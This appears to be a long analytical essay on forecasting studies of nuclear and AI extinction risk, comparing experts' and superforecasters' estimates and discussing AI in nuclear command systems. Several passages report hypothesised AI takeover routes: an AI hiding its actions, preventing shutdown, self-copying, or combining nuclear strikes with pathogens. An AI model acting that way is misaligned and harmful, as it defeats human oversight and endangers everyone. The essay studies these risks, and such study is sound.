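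The hypothesis held for nuclear weapons. Vermeer's team expected some people to survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too dispersed to target directly, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. Even attacks on the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs. The team found the other two methods, pathogens and greenhouse gases, plausible. A combination of pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality, although AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable.

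The comparison with the asteroid is the weakest part of the nuclear argument, because producing less ash than the asteroid did doesn't prove that people would survive. But the conclusion fits what the 2022 teams said about remote populations. Reaching FRI's extinction threshold of 5,000 people would also require killing about 99.99994% of humanity. Even Vermeer's example of a pathogen that kills 99.99% of people would leave 160 times as many survivors as the threshold allows.

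Vermeer's study gives some reason to think that only a small part of the AI extinction risk would come through nuclear weapons, since an AI system trying to kill everyone would do better with other methods. Even a small part of that risk could be a large share of the nuclear extinction risk, which is much lower. Vermeer also describes the threats one at a time, but an AI system could combine them. It might use nuclear weapons to destroy the governments that could stop it and then release a pathogen. Nuclear weapons would count as a cause if the pathogen alone would probably have failed.

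The study is much less relevant to catastrophe than to extinction. Vermeer calls a nuclear war started by AI "cataclysmic", and firing every warhead could easily kill a tenth of humanity. He lists four things AI would need to cause extinction: the objective, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people. A catastrophe requires less, and the worm in team 341's story has no plan to outlive its makers and would not need to persuade anyone or hunt down survivors.

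### AI that misleads or hurries people

Team 337 quoted a forecaster who expected the danger to come from overconfident militaries. The forecaster argued that armed forces adopt new technologies without understanding them deeply and would bring AI into strategic planning the same way, so the possibility of AI leading to nuclear war was "increasing over time". The nearly flat nuclear hazards suggest that the typical participant gave this argument little weight.

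The same forecaster thought non-Western militaries were especially likely to make this mistake because they might not have taken films such as *Terminator* and *WarGames* seriously. There is little sign of this in China. AI Frontiers reports that Chinese leaders want AI to strengthen Beijing's control over military operations, and under the country's rules only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch. The United States, meanwhile, adopted an "AI-first" military strategy in January 2026.

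Team 340 pointed out that AI doesn't have to be generally intelligent to be dangerous. It worried about narrow AI, which performs limited tasks, in areas that already carry catastrophic risks, including war and nuclear material. So even someone who expects general AI only after 2060, and reasonably gives a low forecast for rogue AI before then, has no reason to dismiss the risk of a faulty warning system in the 2030s.

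Teams 338 and 344 disagreed about whether militaries would have any reason to use AI in a nuclear crisis. Team 338 wrote that militaries want to respond faster to a suspected attack, which would push them to integrate AI into the decision, and that they might do so in the mistaken belief that AI is less likely than people to launch by accident. Team 344 replied, in effect, that nuclear war involves built-in delays, so AI's speed would bring no benefit and considerable risk. Its members worried about AI misreading sensor data, not about AI having motives of its own.

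The time leaders have to decide is therefore important. According to AI Frontiers, they have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response. Some new hypersonic weapons manoeuvre around sensors and defences, and could reduce this to less than ten minutes. Leaders under that much pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, advisers proposed many of the most dangerous American options in the early days, and the government had time to reject them.

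This weakens team 344's claim that speed has no value. But a shorter window doesn't have to lead to AI making the decision, since a government whose submarines can survive an attack could wait. AI's contribution to the shorter window is also unclear, because the commentary describes these weapons as using AI-enabled guidance but doesn't estimate how much warning time leaders would lose to similar weapons without it.

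More than 60 people from government, industry, universities and other organisations met in Washington on 10 February 2026 to discuss such problems. The Federation of American Scientists held the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, which funded it, and summarised it in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Participants divided the uses of AI in nuclear systems into eight categories, including weapons research, early warning, maintenance, communications, war planning and advice to leaders. They thought research might be among the less risky uses and that decision support could be extremely risky. One panellist argued that delay can prevent escalation because it leaves time for diplomacy.

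AI Frontiers and the roundtable disagree about AI's role in advising leaders. The commentary considers it very unlikely that a leader would consult AI about a nuclear strike, let alone follow its advice against his own judgement. But the Federation of American Scientists reports that some components of nuclear command, control and communications already include AI. A president who never asks AI whether to launch could still base his judgement on a threat assessment that an AI system helped produce. Keeping a human in the loop is a safeguard only if that person can independently discover that the assessment is wrong. The commentary's own warnings about hallucinations, deepfakes and military deception make it harder to assume that he could.

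The roundtable participants also said that policymakers often don't understand what current models can do, and that AI developers often don't understand nuclear operations. Team 337 made a similar complaint. However, the roundtable participants were people the organisers had invited to discuss the subject, and they did not estimate how often such misunderstandings would cause a war.

AI could also reduce the danger, for example by improving the analysis of surveillance data. The forecasters' method for near misses shows how the two effects combine. If there are 0.4 serious false alarms a year and each has a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war, the annual risk is 0.4 × 1% = 0.4%. If AI halves the number of alarms but leaders, having less time or more trust in the system, become twice as likely to act on each one, the risk is still 0.2 × 2% = 0.4%. If they become four times as likely to act,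 the risk doubles to 0.8%. A test showing that AI produces fewer false alarms would therefore not show that it makes nuclear war less likely.

### AI that changes the military balance

Team 342 wrote that AI might make it easier or harder for a country to destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could use them, or might have little effect on deterrence. Similarly, it wrote that small armed drones may be vulnerable to new defences, and that AI that helps people design a bioweapon may also help them design a vaccine.

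The team remarked that defences take time, so these effects may not cancel out. It expected defences against drones to lag several years behind the drones. If AI made missile submarines visible for five years before navies learned to hide them again, the balance might look unchanged in the long run, but during those five years one government would have a reason to strike and another to fear an attack. Participants at the 2026 roundtable raised the same problem, that countries might use their weapons early because they expected to lose them.

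To carry out a successful first strike, a country has to locate nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons. If the enemy has ten missile submarines at sea, and the attacker has the same, independent chance of locating each one, the chance of locating all ten is that probability raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of locating each submarine | Chance of locating all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% |
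| 99% | 90% |

Raising the chance of detecting each submarine from 10% to 50% would barely affect the chance of a disarming strike, but raising it from 90% to 99% would greatly increase it. Team 342's suggestion that AI may not matter much is therefore reasonable for moderate improvements in detection. The calculation may understate the danger, because the chances are unlikely to be independent, as a new way of detecting one submarine would probably work on the others.

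Governments might act on a mistaken belief about the balance of power even if AI never makes submarines visible. AI Frontiers notes that China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads to the American 3,700, but that leaders seem to regard falling behind in AI as total defeat. They also can't count an enemy's AI capabilities the way they can count its missiles. In the 1950s, Americans wrongly believed that they were behind the Soviet Union in bombers and then in missiles. According to AI Frontiers, these beliefs in a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" contributed to the Cuban missile crisis.

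The AI Frontiers commentary doesn't estimate how much an AI arms race would raise the risk of nuclear war. The Cold War is a mixed precedent because it included dangerous mistakes about the military balance but also four decades without a nuclear war between the superpowers. A forecaster could accept all of the commentary's claims about arms races and still not know whether to raise a 4% forecast to 4.1% or to 8%.

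## Why experts and superforecasters disagreed and did not converge

The nuclear experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 7.4 times the superforecasters', and months of argument did little to narrow the gap. Most of the difference was about what would follow a nuclear catastrophe. For nuclear weapons to cause extinction, they must first cause a catastrophe, which must then leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Each group's extinction forecast is therefore roughly the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that it ends in extinction:

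Nuclear experts: 8% × 6.9% = 0.55%

Superforecasters: 4% × 1.85% = 0.074%

The experts thought a nuclear catastrophe was twice as likely as the superforecasters did, and their forecasts imply that one would be 3.7 times as likely to end in extinction. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the first difference accounts for about 35% of the gap between the two groups' extinction forecasts and the second for about 65%.

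For 2030 the gap can be split further, because participants also forecast whether a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by then.

| By 2030 | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon kills over 1,000 people | 4% | 4.5% | 1.1 |
| If so, a catastrophe follows | 12.5% | 22% | 1.8 |
| If a catastrophe happens, it ends in extinction | 0.2% | 2% | 10 |
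| Extinction | 0.001% | 0.02% | 20 |

On these figures, the groups hardly disagreed about whether someone would use a nuclear weapon. Only four nuclear experts answered that question, so the ratios of 1.1 and 1.8 are unreliable. The tenfold difference over extinction doesn't depend on their answers.

### Nuclear winter and expert knowledge

The figures fit the Forecasting Research Institute's tentative suggestion that the groups disagreed mainly about nuclear winter. That disagreement may also explain part of the twofold gap in their catastrophe forecasts. Explosions alone would probably not kill 800 million people, so a forecaster who expects a mild nuclear winter has reason to lower the catastrophe forecast too.

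The dispute about the climate probably explains only part of the disagreement. The chance of extinction after a catastrophe also depends on whether isolated communities could survive without trade, and on how quickly they would die out if they couldn't. A dispute about the climate alone should separate the groups by about the same factor at every date, but the factor falls from 10 for 2030 to 6.5 for 2050 and 3.7 for 2100. The superforecasters may have given more weight to the argument that survivors would take decades to die out. They may also have been more willing to give extremely small probabilities.

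Specialist knowledge can't explain the gap on catastrophe, since experts in other fields also gave 8%, but it might explain some of the disagreement about extinction. The non-domain experts' medians imply a 2.4% chance that a nuclear catastrophe would lead to extinction, much closer to the superforecasters' 1.85% than to the nuclear experts' 6.9%, so the nuclear experts may have known something about the aftermath of a nuclear war that the others didn't. However, the medians of the general x-risk experts, who did not specialize in nuclear weapons, imply 9.7%.

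All these comparisons rest on very few people. The 13 nuclear experts were not a random sample of their profession. Even if they had been, a 95% confidence interval for the profession's median answer would run from their third-lowest answer to their third-highest, which is a wide interval when answers differ by orders of magnitude.

Outside reviewers apparently wanted more analysis of this kind. The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research outside the journal system, released *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* on 29 July 2024 and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* on 1 August. It later used Claude, an AI model, to compare FRI's original report with the version in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. According to the comparison, FRI had not adopted several major suggestions, including further statistical inference, though the Unjournal acknowledged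 that this might be wrong.

### The larger gap on AI

The AI forecasts for 2100 split quite differently:

AI experts: 12% × 25% = 3%

Superforecasters: 2.13% × 18% = 0.38%

The experts' forecast for an AI catastrophe was 5.6 times as high as the superforecasters', but their implied chance that such a catastrophe would end in extinction was only 1.4 times as high. On a logarithmic scale, more than 80% of the gap between the two groups' AI extinction forecasts therefore comes from disagreement about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

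This is surprising, because participants argued at length about whether AI could kill everyone. According to Hadshar, sceptics thought the logistics would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. They also argued that people would defend themselves, and that AI might strengthen security as well as weaken it. Others replied that an AI system could use nanobots, engineered pathogens or attacks on supply chains, could improve itself until new methods became available, and might need to succeed only once. This dispute probably did little to separate the groups' forecasts for 2100, since the figures of 18% and 25% are similar. It may have mattered more for 2050, when the implied chances were 4% for the superforecasters and 22% for the AI experts.

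FRI concluded that the superforecasters' doubts about AI risk did not come mainly from expecting AI progress to stall. Most participants in both groups expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2100, though the experts were somewhat more confident. The superforecasters' median date for an AI system passing a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation, was 2060, and the experts' was 2045. FRI found little or no difference between the groups on three questions about AI benchmarks in 2030.

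The survey after the tournament supports the same conclusion. Among respondents, the AI experts' tournament forecast for AI extinction was about nine times the superforecasters'. When both groups were told to assume AGI by 2070, the experts' median was still six times as high. If respondents took the question to be about extinction caused by AI, agreeing that AGI would arrive by 2070 would have removed only a small part of the gap.

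AGI could mean anything from a system that does office work as well as people to one that soon far surpasses them. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most of his colleagues, found large disagreements about whether AI would have a big impact this century. In an account quoted on Astral Codex Ten, he guesses that about half of the disagreement was about how powerful AI would become. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, points out that the tournament had no question about superintelligence, so the forecasts can't be used to test McCluskey's guess.

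The groups may also have differed over whether AI would be misaligned, that is, pursue goals its makers did not intend. In Hadshar's summary, sceptics argued that AI would have no ill intent, that safety research is growing and AI could help with it, and that AI might look for resources in space instead of on Earth. Others argued that even without malice, an AI system might act first to prevent people from shutting it down, use up resources that people need, or cool the planet to suit its machines. Several AI systems might also fight over resources, with people as collateral damage. Some participants thought that safety research was falling behind and that developers might get only a few attempts at alignment.

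The most likely sources of most of the gap are the extra power that the experts may have expected AI to have and the chance that such AI would be misaligned, but the evidence for this comes largely from ruling out other explanations. FRI did not ask for a probability of misalignment, so nobody can calculate how much of the gap it explains.

### Pessimism about everything

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants' estimates were highly correlated across risks, so some of the disagreement may have had little to do with AI or nuclear weapons. In an interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger suggested that the correlation might reflect beliefs about how fragile or resilient the world is, such as whether regulators generally respond well to danger.

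The nuclear forecasts give a rough idea of how much general pessimism could matter. If the AI specialists among the non-domain experts were typical of that group, their forecasts were twice as high as the superforecasters' for nuclear catastrophe and 5.6 times as high for AI catastrophe. A general pessimism that doubled their forecasts for every risk would account for about 40% of the AI gap on a logarithmic scale, leaving a factor of 2.8 specific to AI. For extinction, the same calculation gives about 46%.

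This calculation doesn't show whether general pessimism reflects beliefs about the world or habits in using small probabilities. One participant might habitually write 1% for "very unlikely" where another writes 0.01%, and the first would then look consistently more pessimistic. Karger said that nobody really knows how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events.

### How little the debate changed

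The tournament gave participants months to persuade one another and a financial incentive to do so, but Karger's 2023 report describes their convergence as minimal. The AI experts and superforecasters finished with medians of 3% and 0.38%, respectively, which differ by a factor of eight. If the two groups had trusted each other's judgment equally, they might have met at about 1.1%, the geometric mean of those figures.

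McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the debate over too many questions. They asked each participant to focus on at least 15 of the 59 questions and encouraged them to look at more. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman abilities. He also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he met, and felt he knew as much about AI risk as the experts. But he saw only a small part of the tournament, and FRI says its experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories.

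McCluskey's one clear success in persuading someone about AI shows how slow persuasion could be. A participant doubted that AI could understand causality, and McCluskey referred him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about cause and effect. The participant came to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the participant had other, similar doubts that he never got around to describing.

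Other participants said people put in less effort later on. People had already been working for months when the organisers brought superforecasters and experts together, and one participant recalled that posting in the forum was no longer required, as it had been in the first team stage. This participant thought other causes mattered more, and wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

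Alexander similarly suggests that many participants had not seen the arguments that AI could cause human extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion that also covered many other questions was too little time to absorb them. He doubts that bad incentives or a lack of ability explain the result. He also considers whether the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made the forecasts out of date, but when FRI asked a few participants in May 2023 whether they wanted to change their forecasts, most did not.

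### A longer debate about AI

FRI's next study gave people who disagreed about AI much more time to discuss it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, held in April and May 2023. FRI recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts, and 11 who were concerned about it, all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the study's funder, and others in the effective altruism community recommended the concerned participants.

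Participants read background material, forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and argued online and in video calls. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or annual world output stayed below $1 trillion. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

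| Median forecast of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |

FRI chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap was far larger than in the XPT. It fell from a factor of 250 to about 170, but only some of that drop can be credited to argument. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after GPT-4.

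This is moderate evidence against Alexander's explanation. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys, so the disagreement did not depend on misunderstanding. In his 2024 interview, Karger said he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. But the study can't rule out that it would have, and the concerned group spent less than half as much time on the project as the sceptics.

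FRI also asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

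Neither group expected to change its forecast much, partly because the sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely. According to Karger, they gave it about a 1% chance, but would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The concerned group would become less worried if METR did not find this danger, because years of progress would have passed without it appearing. The groups could therefore move towards each other whatever METR found.

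The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics' were about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. One exception on the concerned side was whether at least two major powers would declare war on each other by 2030 and fight for at least a year. Karger suggested that such a war might lead governments to rush AI development, which would increase several kinds of AI risk. This reverses the usual concern about AI and nuclear weapons, which is that more dangerous AI would cause a great-power war.

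The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, of a severe harm from AI within 1,000 years. Severe harms included extinction, a halving of the population, and very low human well-being.

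The groups differed greatly on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with medians of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Their forecasts for the next 1,000 years were closer, at 30% and 40%, but that question covered more kinds of harm as well as more time. Someone might think it quite likely that AI will eventually make people miserable and still consider extinction very unlikely at any date. It is therefore unclear how much of the agreement came from the longer period and how much from the broader definition, and whether the groups disagreed mainly about timing.

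Participants still disagreed on four questions about AI: how soon it would far surpass people in every relevant respect, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would still be difficult for it, and how well society would respond. Some sceptics nevertheless considered their own forecasts alarmingly high. One thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

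### Did FRI recruit worried experts?

About 42% of the 2022 experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, so their median risk estimates may have been higher than those of their professions as a whole. Joining the tournament was also more unusual for an expert than for a superforecaster, who already forecast as a hobby.

The XPT's AI forecasts can be used to estimate roughly how large this selection effect could be. Nearly all the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 fell between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. An exactly even spread would have a median of 3.2%, close to their actual 3%. Suppose that 42% of the AI experts were meetup-goers and that every one of them was more worried than every other AI expert. Without them, the median would fall to about 0.7%, still nearly twice the superforecasters' 0.38%. Selection could explain most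 of the gap, but only under an assumption as extreme as this one, or if the proportion of meetup-goers was much higher among the AI experts than among experts in general.

It is also hard to tell whether the experts' greater concern came from selection or knowledge. In FRI's survey, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk. They may have done that work because they were worried, or become worried because of what they learned. Even if selection explains why the groups started far apart, it doesn't explain why they stayed there, because a worried expert can still be persuaded by a good argument.

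### Which history to learn from

Superforecasters typically start from base rates. McCluskey thought many of them saw recent AI progress as more of the hype that had led to disappointment for 75 years. Sceptics also remembered earlier technologies, such as the internet, that had raised economic growth less than people predicted. In the 2023 study, the sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted that arguments with many logical steps were useful for forecasting.

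This probably explains much of their scepticism about AI, but a preference for history doesn't always produce low forecasts. A simple statistical treatment of the nuclear record gives a much higher probability of catastrophe than either group's median. The concerned participants in the 2023 study also drew on history, noting that less intelligent species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them. The groups disagreed about which part of history resembles the arrival of advanced AI, and counting past events can't settle that disagreement.

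Alexander argues that experts and superforecasters agreed wherever there was clear past data and disagreed only about unprecedented events such as global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. But they also disagreed about naturally occurring plagues, for which he considers the centuries of historical data a good guide. The experts said 8% and the superforecasters 4%, the same twofold difference as on nuclear catastrophe. A lack of precedents may still have widened the gap on AI.

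### Lower estimates from the best predictors of other people

Among both experts and superforecasters, participants with higher reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. If the score measures good judgment, the low forecasts deserve more weight, and the forecasts of well-calibrated people in the two groups may have been closer together than the group medians were.

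The table shows the ratio of the AI experts' medians to the superforecasters', for the full groups and for the top fifth of each group by reciprocal score.

| AI risk | All participants | Top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 35 | 30 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 200 | 3 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 37 | 40 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 7.9 | 2.7 |

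The top-scoring experts and superforecasters were closer together on most questions, but the gap between them on extinction by 2050 was slightly larger. The top fifth included only five AI experts, so none of these ratios is reliable.

Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters may have scored higher because they knew one another, but this doesn't explain why the higher-scoring experts were less worried than their colleagues.

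A simpler explanation is that people assume others think as they do. A participant whose own estimate is close to the median will predict the median well without special insight. One who believes the risk is 30% will tend to overestimate the median and score badly, even if 30% is right.

The scoring method could add to this effect. Suppose the median to be predicted is 3% and the penalty is the square of the error. Guesses of 30% and 0.3% are both wrong by a factor of ten, but the penalty for the high guess is 0.27² = 0.0729, which is 100 times the penalty of 0.027² = 0.000729 for the low one. Participants who tend to give small numbers therefore risk a much smaller penalty than those who tend to give large ones.

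Hadshar mentions some evidence that people with good reciprocal scores also forecast near-term events more accurately. But *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's account of its later study of accuracy in the XPT, reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. So the link between low estimates and good reciprocal scores is weak evidence that the low estimates are better.

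### Looking for confirmation

In their 2025 journal paper, Karger and colleagues suggest that participants did not converge because they looked for evidence to support what they already believed, and did so more freely when they were unlikely to face embarrassing feedback about their accuracy. Four months of sharing evidence should have brought ideal Bayesian reasoners, who revise their probabilities exactly as the evidence requires, closer together.

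Feedback on forecasts for 2100 is distant and would also be weak. As Alexander points out, humanity's survival would hardly show whether 3% or 0.4% had been the better forecast of AI extinction. It would favour the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.03.

To support their explanation, Karger and colleagues report that people who strongly believed in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the long run, but not about the short run. They also report that these people overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts of AI risk.

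Neither finding is decisive. An unbiased person who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is much more powerful should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating how many people share one's view is a common mistake, and it doesn't show that the view is wrong. The evidence is also about the most worried participants, and if confirmation-seeking explains the impasse, it must also explain why the superforecasters barely moved.

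People may also have had a more reasonable motive for not changing their views. Experts could discount superforecasters for knowing little about the subject, and superforecasters could discount experts for having no record of accurate forecasts. In the 2023 collaboration, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely a sensible inference than conformity, since people whose reasoning one trusts have probably learned something new if they change their minds. But if everyone waits for trusted peers to change their minds first, even a good argument may persuade nobody.

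## The 2024 studies that asked about nuclear risk again

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) worked with the Open Nuclear Network, a programme of Pax Sapiens, to question a much larger group of nuclear specialists than had taken part in the XPT. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, while the median superforecaster gave 1%. The median expert also estimated that the risk would fall by 20% if the main nuclear powers restricted AI in their command systems, and the median superforecaster estimated 7%. These figures come closer to measuring AI's share of nuclear risk than anything in the XPT.

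In an earlier project, published in September 2022, the Institute for Security and Technology and Metaculus asked how likely the United States and China were to put AI into those systems at all.

### Who took part in the 2024 study

FRI began by interviewing 14 people with long experience of nuclear policy, to find questions whose answers would change their view of the risk. It then recruited experts by emailing 514 specialists and advertising through professional networks, requiring either five years of relevant experience or two years and a graduate degree. The first survey, which ran from March to May 2024, covered events that might raise or lower the risk, and 110 experts and 41 superforecasters completed it. The second, from June to August, covered policies, and all but three participants completed it. The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys. Unlike participants in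 the XPT, they did not argue in teams.

The expert sample was more than eight times as large as the XPT's group of 13 nuclear specialists. But most of the experts worked at universities or think tanks, and very few came from Russia, China or the Koreas, partly because the survey was only in English.

The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 1% to 18.5%, compared with 0.15% to 2.3% for the superforecasters. A separate sample of the public gave a median of 10%. Experts who considered nuclear deterrence inherently fragile gave somewhat higher forecasts than those who considered it robust, but the difference was not statistically significant, and superforecasters who considered it fragile gave lower forecasts than those who considered it robust.

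### The wars they feared

Participants thought Russia and NATO were slightly more likely than any other pair of adversaries to cause a nuclear catastrophe. Among experts who had not named a given region as their specialty, the median share of the risk was 20% for Russia and NATO, 20% for the Korean Peninsula, 15% for India and Pakistan, and 10% for China and the United States. The survey also listed Israel and Iran. Korea specialists gave Korea 28%, and they were the only specialists who differed significantly from everyone else about their own region.

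Participants estimated the probability of each of a long list of events by 2030, and how their forecast of catastrophe by 2045 would change if the event happened. The table gives the medians for the events most relevant here. A multiplier of 3 means the participant's forecast would triple. The wars in the table are conflicts with more than 500 deaths in a calendar year.

| Event by 2030 | Experts: probability | Experts: multiplier | Superforecasters: probability | Superforecasters: multiplier |
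|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nuclear detonation | 1% | 4 | 0.5% | 6.7 |
| Inadvertent detonation | 1.3% | 3 | 0.1% | 3 |
| Accidental detonation | 1% | 1 | 0.05% | 1 |
| War between Russia and the US | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| War between Russia and another NATO state | 10% | 3 | 5.5% | 1.9 |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| War between India and Pakistan | 20% | 1.4 | 6.5% | 1 |
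| Iran acquires a nuclear weapon | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 |
| A non-state actor acquires one | 1% | 2 | 0.3% | 1.8 |

In an inadvertent detonation, a state wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. An accidental detonation happens without any order from leaders. Roughly 15% of participants would lower their forecast after an accidental detonation because they think it might frighten governments into being more careful.

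Inadvertent launch is the scenario most relevant to AI, because a faulty AI system could cause one by misleading the people in charge. The experts thought an inadvertent launch 13 times as likely as the superforecasters did, but deliberate use only twice as likely. Each event's contribution to the risk is roughly its probability multiplied by the forecast probability of catastrophe if it happens. For the experts, inadvertent and deliberate launches before 2030 each contribute about 0.2 percentage points. For the superforecasters, inadvertent launches contribute 0.003 points and deliberate ones 0.034, so the risk that AI could increase through false alarms was much smaller in their view.

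Several events that worry arms controllers would leave the median participant's forecast unchanged. One was a finding by an expert panel that better detection had made American, Russian or Chinese missile submarines significantly less reliable as a means of retaliation. Some XPT participants had feared that AI would make a first strike more feasible, and finding submarines is the obvious way it could do so. The median participant in 2024 evidently did not think a loss of submarine reliability would matter much, at least if it happened by 2030. A minority did, but they disagreed about whether it would raise or lower the risk.

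FRI also asked about an agreement to ban cyberattacks on nuclear command systems and about a declaration by all openly nuclear-armed states that humans would remain in control of launches. Williams and colleagues instead singled out wars between nuclear powers and the spread of weapons to new owners as the main drivers of risk.

### Do the 2022 and 2024 forecasts agree?

In the XPT, the superforecasters' median probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2050 was 1.83%. In 2024, superforecasters gave only 1% to a nuclear event by 2045 with a death threshold about one-eightieth as high. The nuclear experts' medians were 3.4% in 2022 and 5% in 2024, which is consistent with the lower threshold being easier to meet.

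The forecasts cover different periods. Applying the annual hazards implied by the XPT forecasts to spring 2024 through the end of 2044 corrects for this and gives these figures.

| Group | Over 800 million deaths, implied by the 2022 forecasts | Over 10 million deaths, forecast in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1.3% | 1% |
| Nuclear experts | 2.5% | 5% |

Any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the second figure in each row should be larger, probably by a good margin. The 2022 forecasts give a rough idea of the margin. Superforecasters then thought that about one in eight nuclear attacks with more than 1,000 deaths would become a catastrophe in the XPT's sense. If that ratio held throughout, they would have given such attacks a chance of about 11% over the same period, and the chance of an event with 10 million deaths should be between 1.3% and 11%. Their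 2024 answer was below that range. The same calculation for the experts gives a range of 2.5% to 11%, and their answer of 5% is well within it.

The sample of 41 superforecasters is small enough that chance could explain why their figure is 1% and not 1.3%. It is much harder to explain by chance why the figure isn't 3% or 4%, since three quarters of them gave 2.3% or less.

The change came from the superforecasters' lower forecasts of nuclear use in the next few years. Their XPT medians for a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people imply a chance of about 2.6% from spring 2024 to the end of 2029. In the 2024 survey, their medians for deliberate, inadvertent and accidental detonations over that period add up to 0.65%, a quarter of the earlier figure. Adding medians is crude, but the new questions had no minimum number of deaths, so the total should have been higher. The experts' forecasts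 hardly changed. Those of the four nuclear experts who answered in 2022 imply 2.7%, and the experts' 2024 medians add up to 3.3%.

Superforecasters in 2024 therefore seem to have thought nuclear use much less likely than those in 2022 did, though the two groups may have agreed about how bad a nuclear war would be. One possible reason is that the XPT began four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, while by the spring of 2024 the war had gone on for two years without a nuclear weapon being used, which would be a reason to lower a forecast. But the XPT forecasters already expected the danger to subside after 2024, and the 2.6% figure already includes that expected decline.

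The people and the procedure had changed too. The 41 superforecasters had volunteered for a survey about nuclear weapons alone, while the XPT's 88 had signed up for a tournament on every major threat to humanity. The XPT participants had also spent months reading one another's arguments, and had seen a list of earlier estimates that included a 10% chance of nuclear war killing a billion people. If that list raised their forecasts, the 2022 figures were higher than the forecasters' own judgment warranted. Separating these explanations would require asking the same people both questions.

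The death threshold in the question may have affected answers less than it should have. People asked about 10 million deaths and people asked about 800 million may both picture a large nuclear war and estimate the probability of that. This would explain why their answers differed so little.

Experts' estimates also varied in older surveys. Williams and colleagues list a 1997 survey in which 11 nuclear experts gave a median of 29% for the use of nuclear weapons in combat within 50 years, or 0.68% a year. In 2005 the Lugar Survey, run by US Senator Richard Lugar, asked 79 specialists in non-proliferation and national security about a nuclear attack within ten years. Their median was 20%, or 2.2% a year. The experts' total for all detonations in the 2024 survey was about 0.6% a year. The surveys asked about somewhat different events, but it appears to be normal for groups of specialists to differ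 by a factor of three or four.

Forecasts this unstable weaken the limits on AI's share that the XPT medians imply. The superforecasters' answers limited that share to about half by 2100, but the limit would disappear if their nuclear forecast halved and their AI forecast stayed the same.

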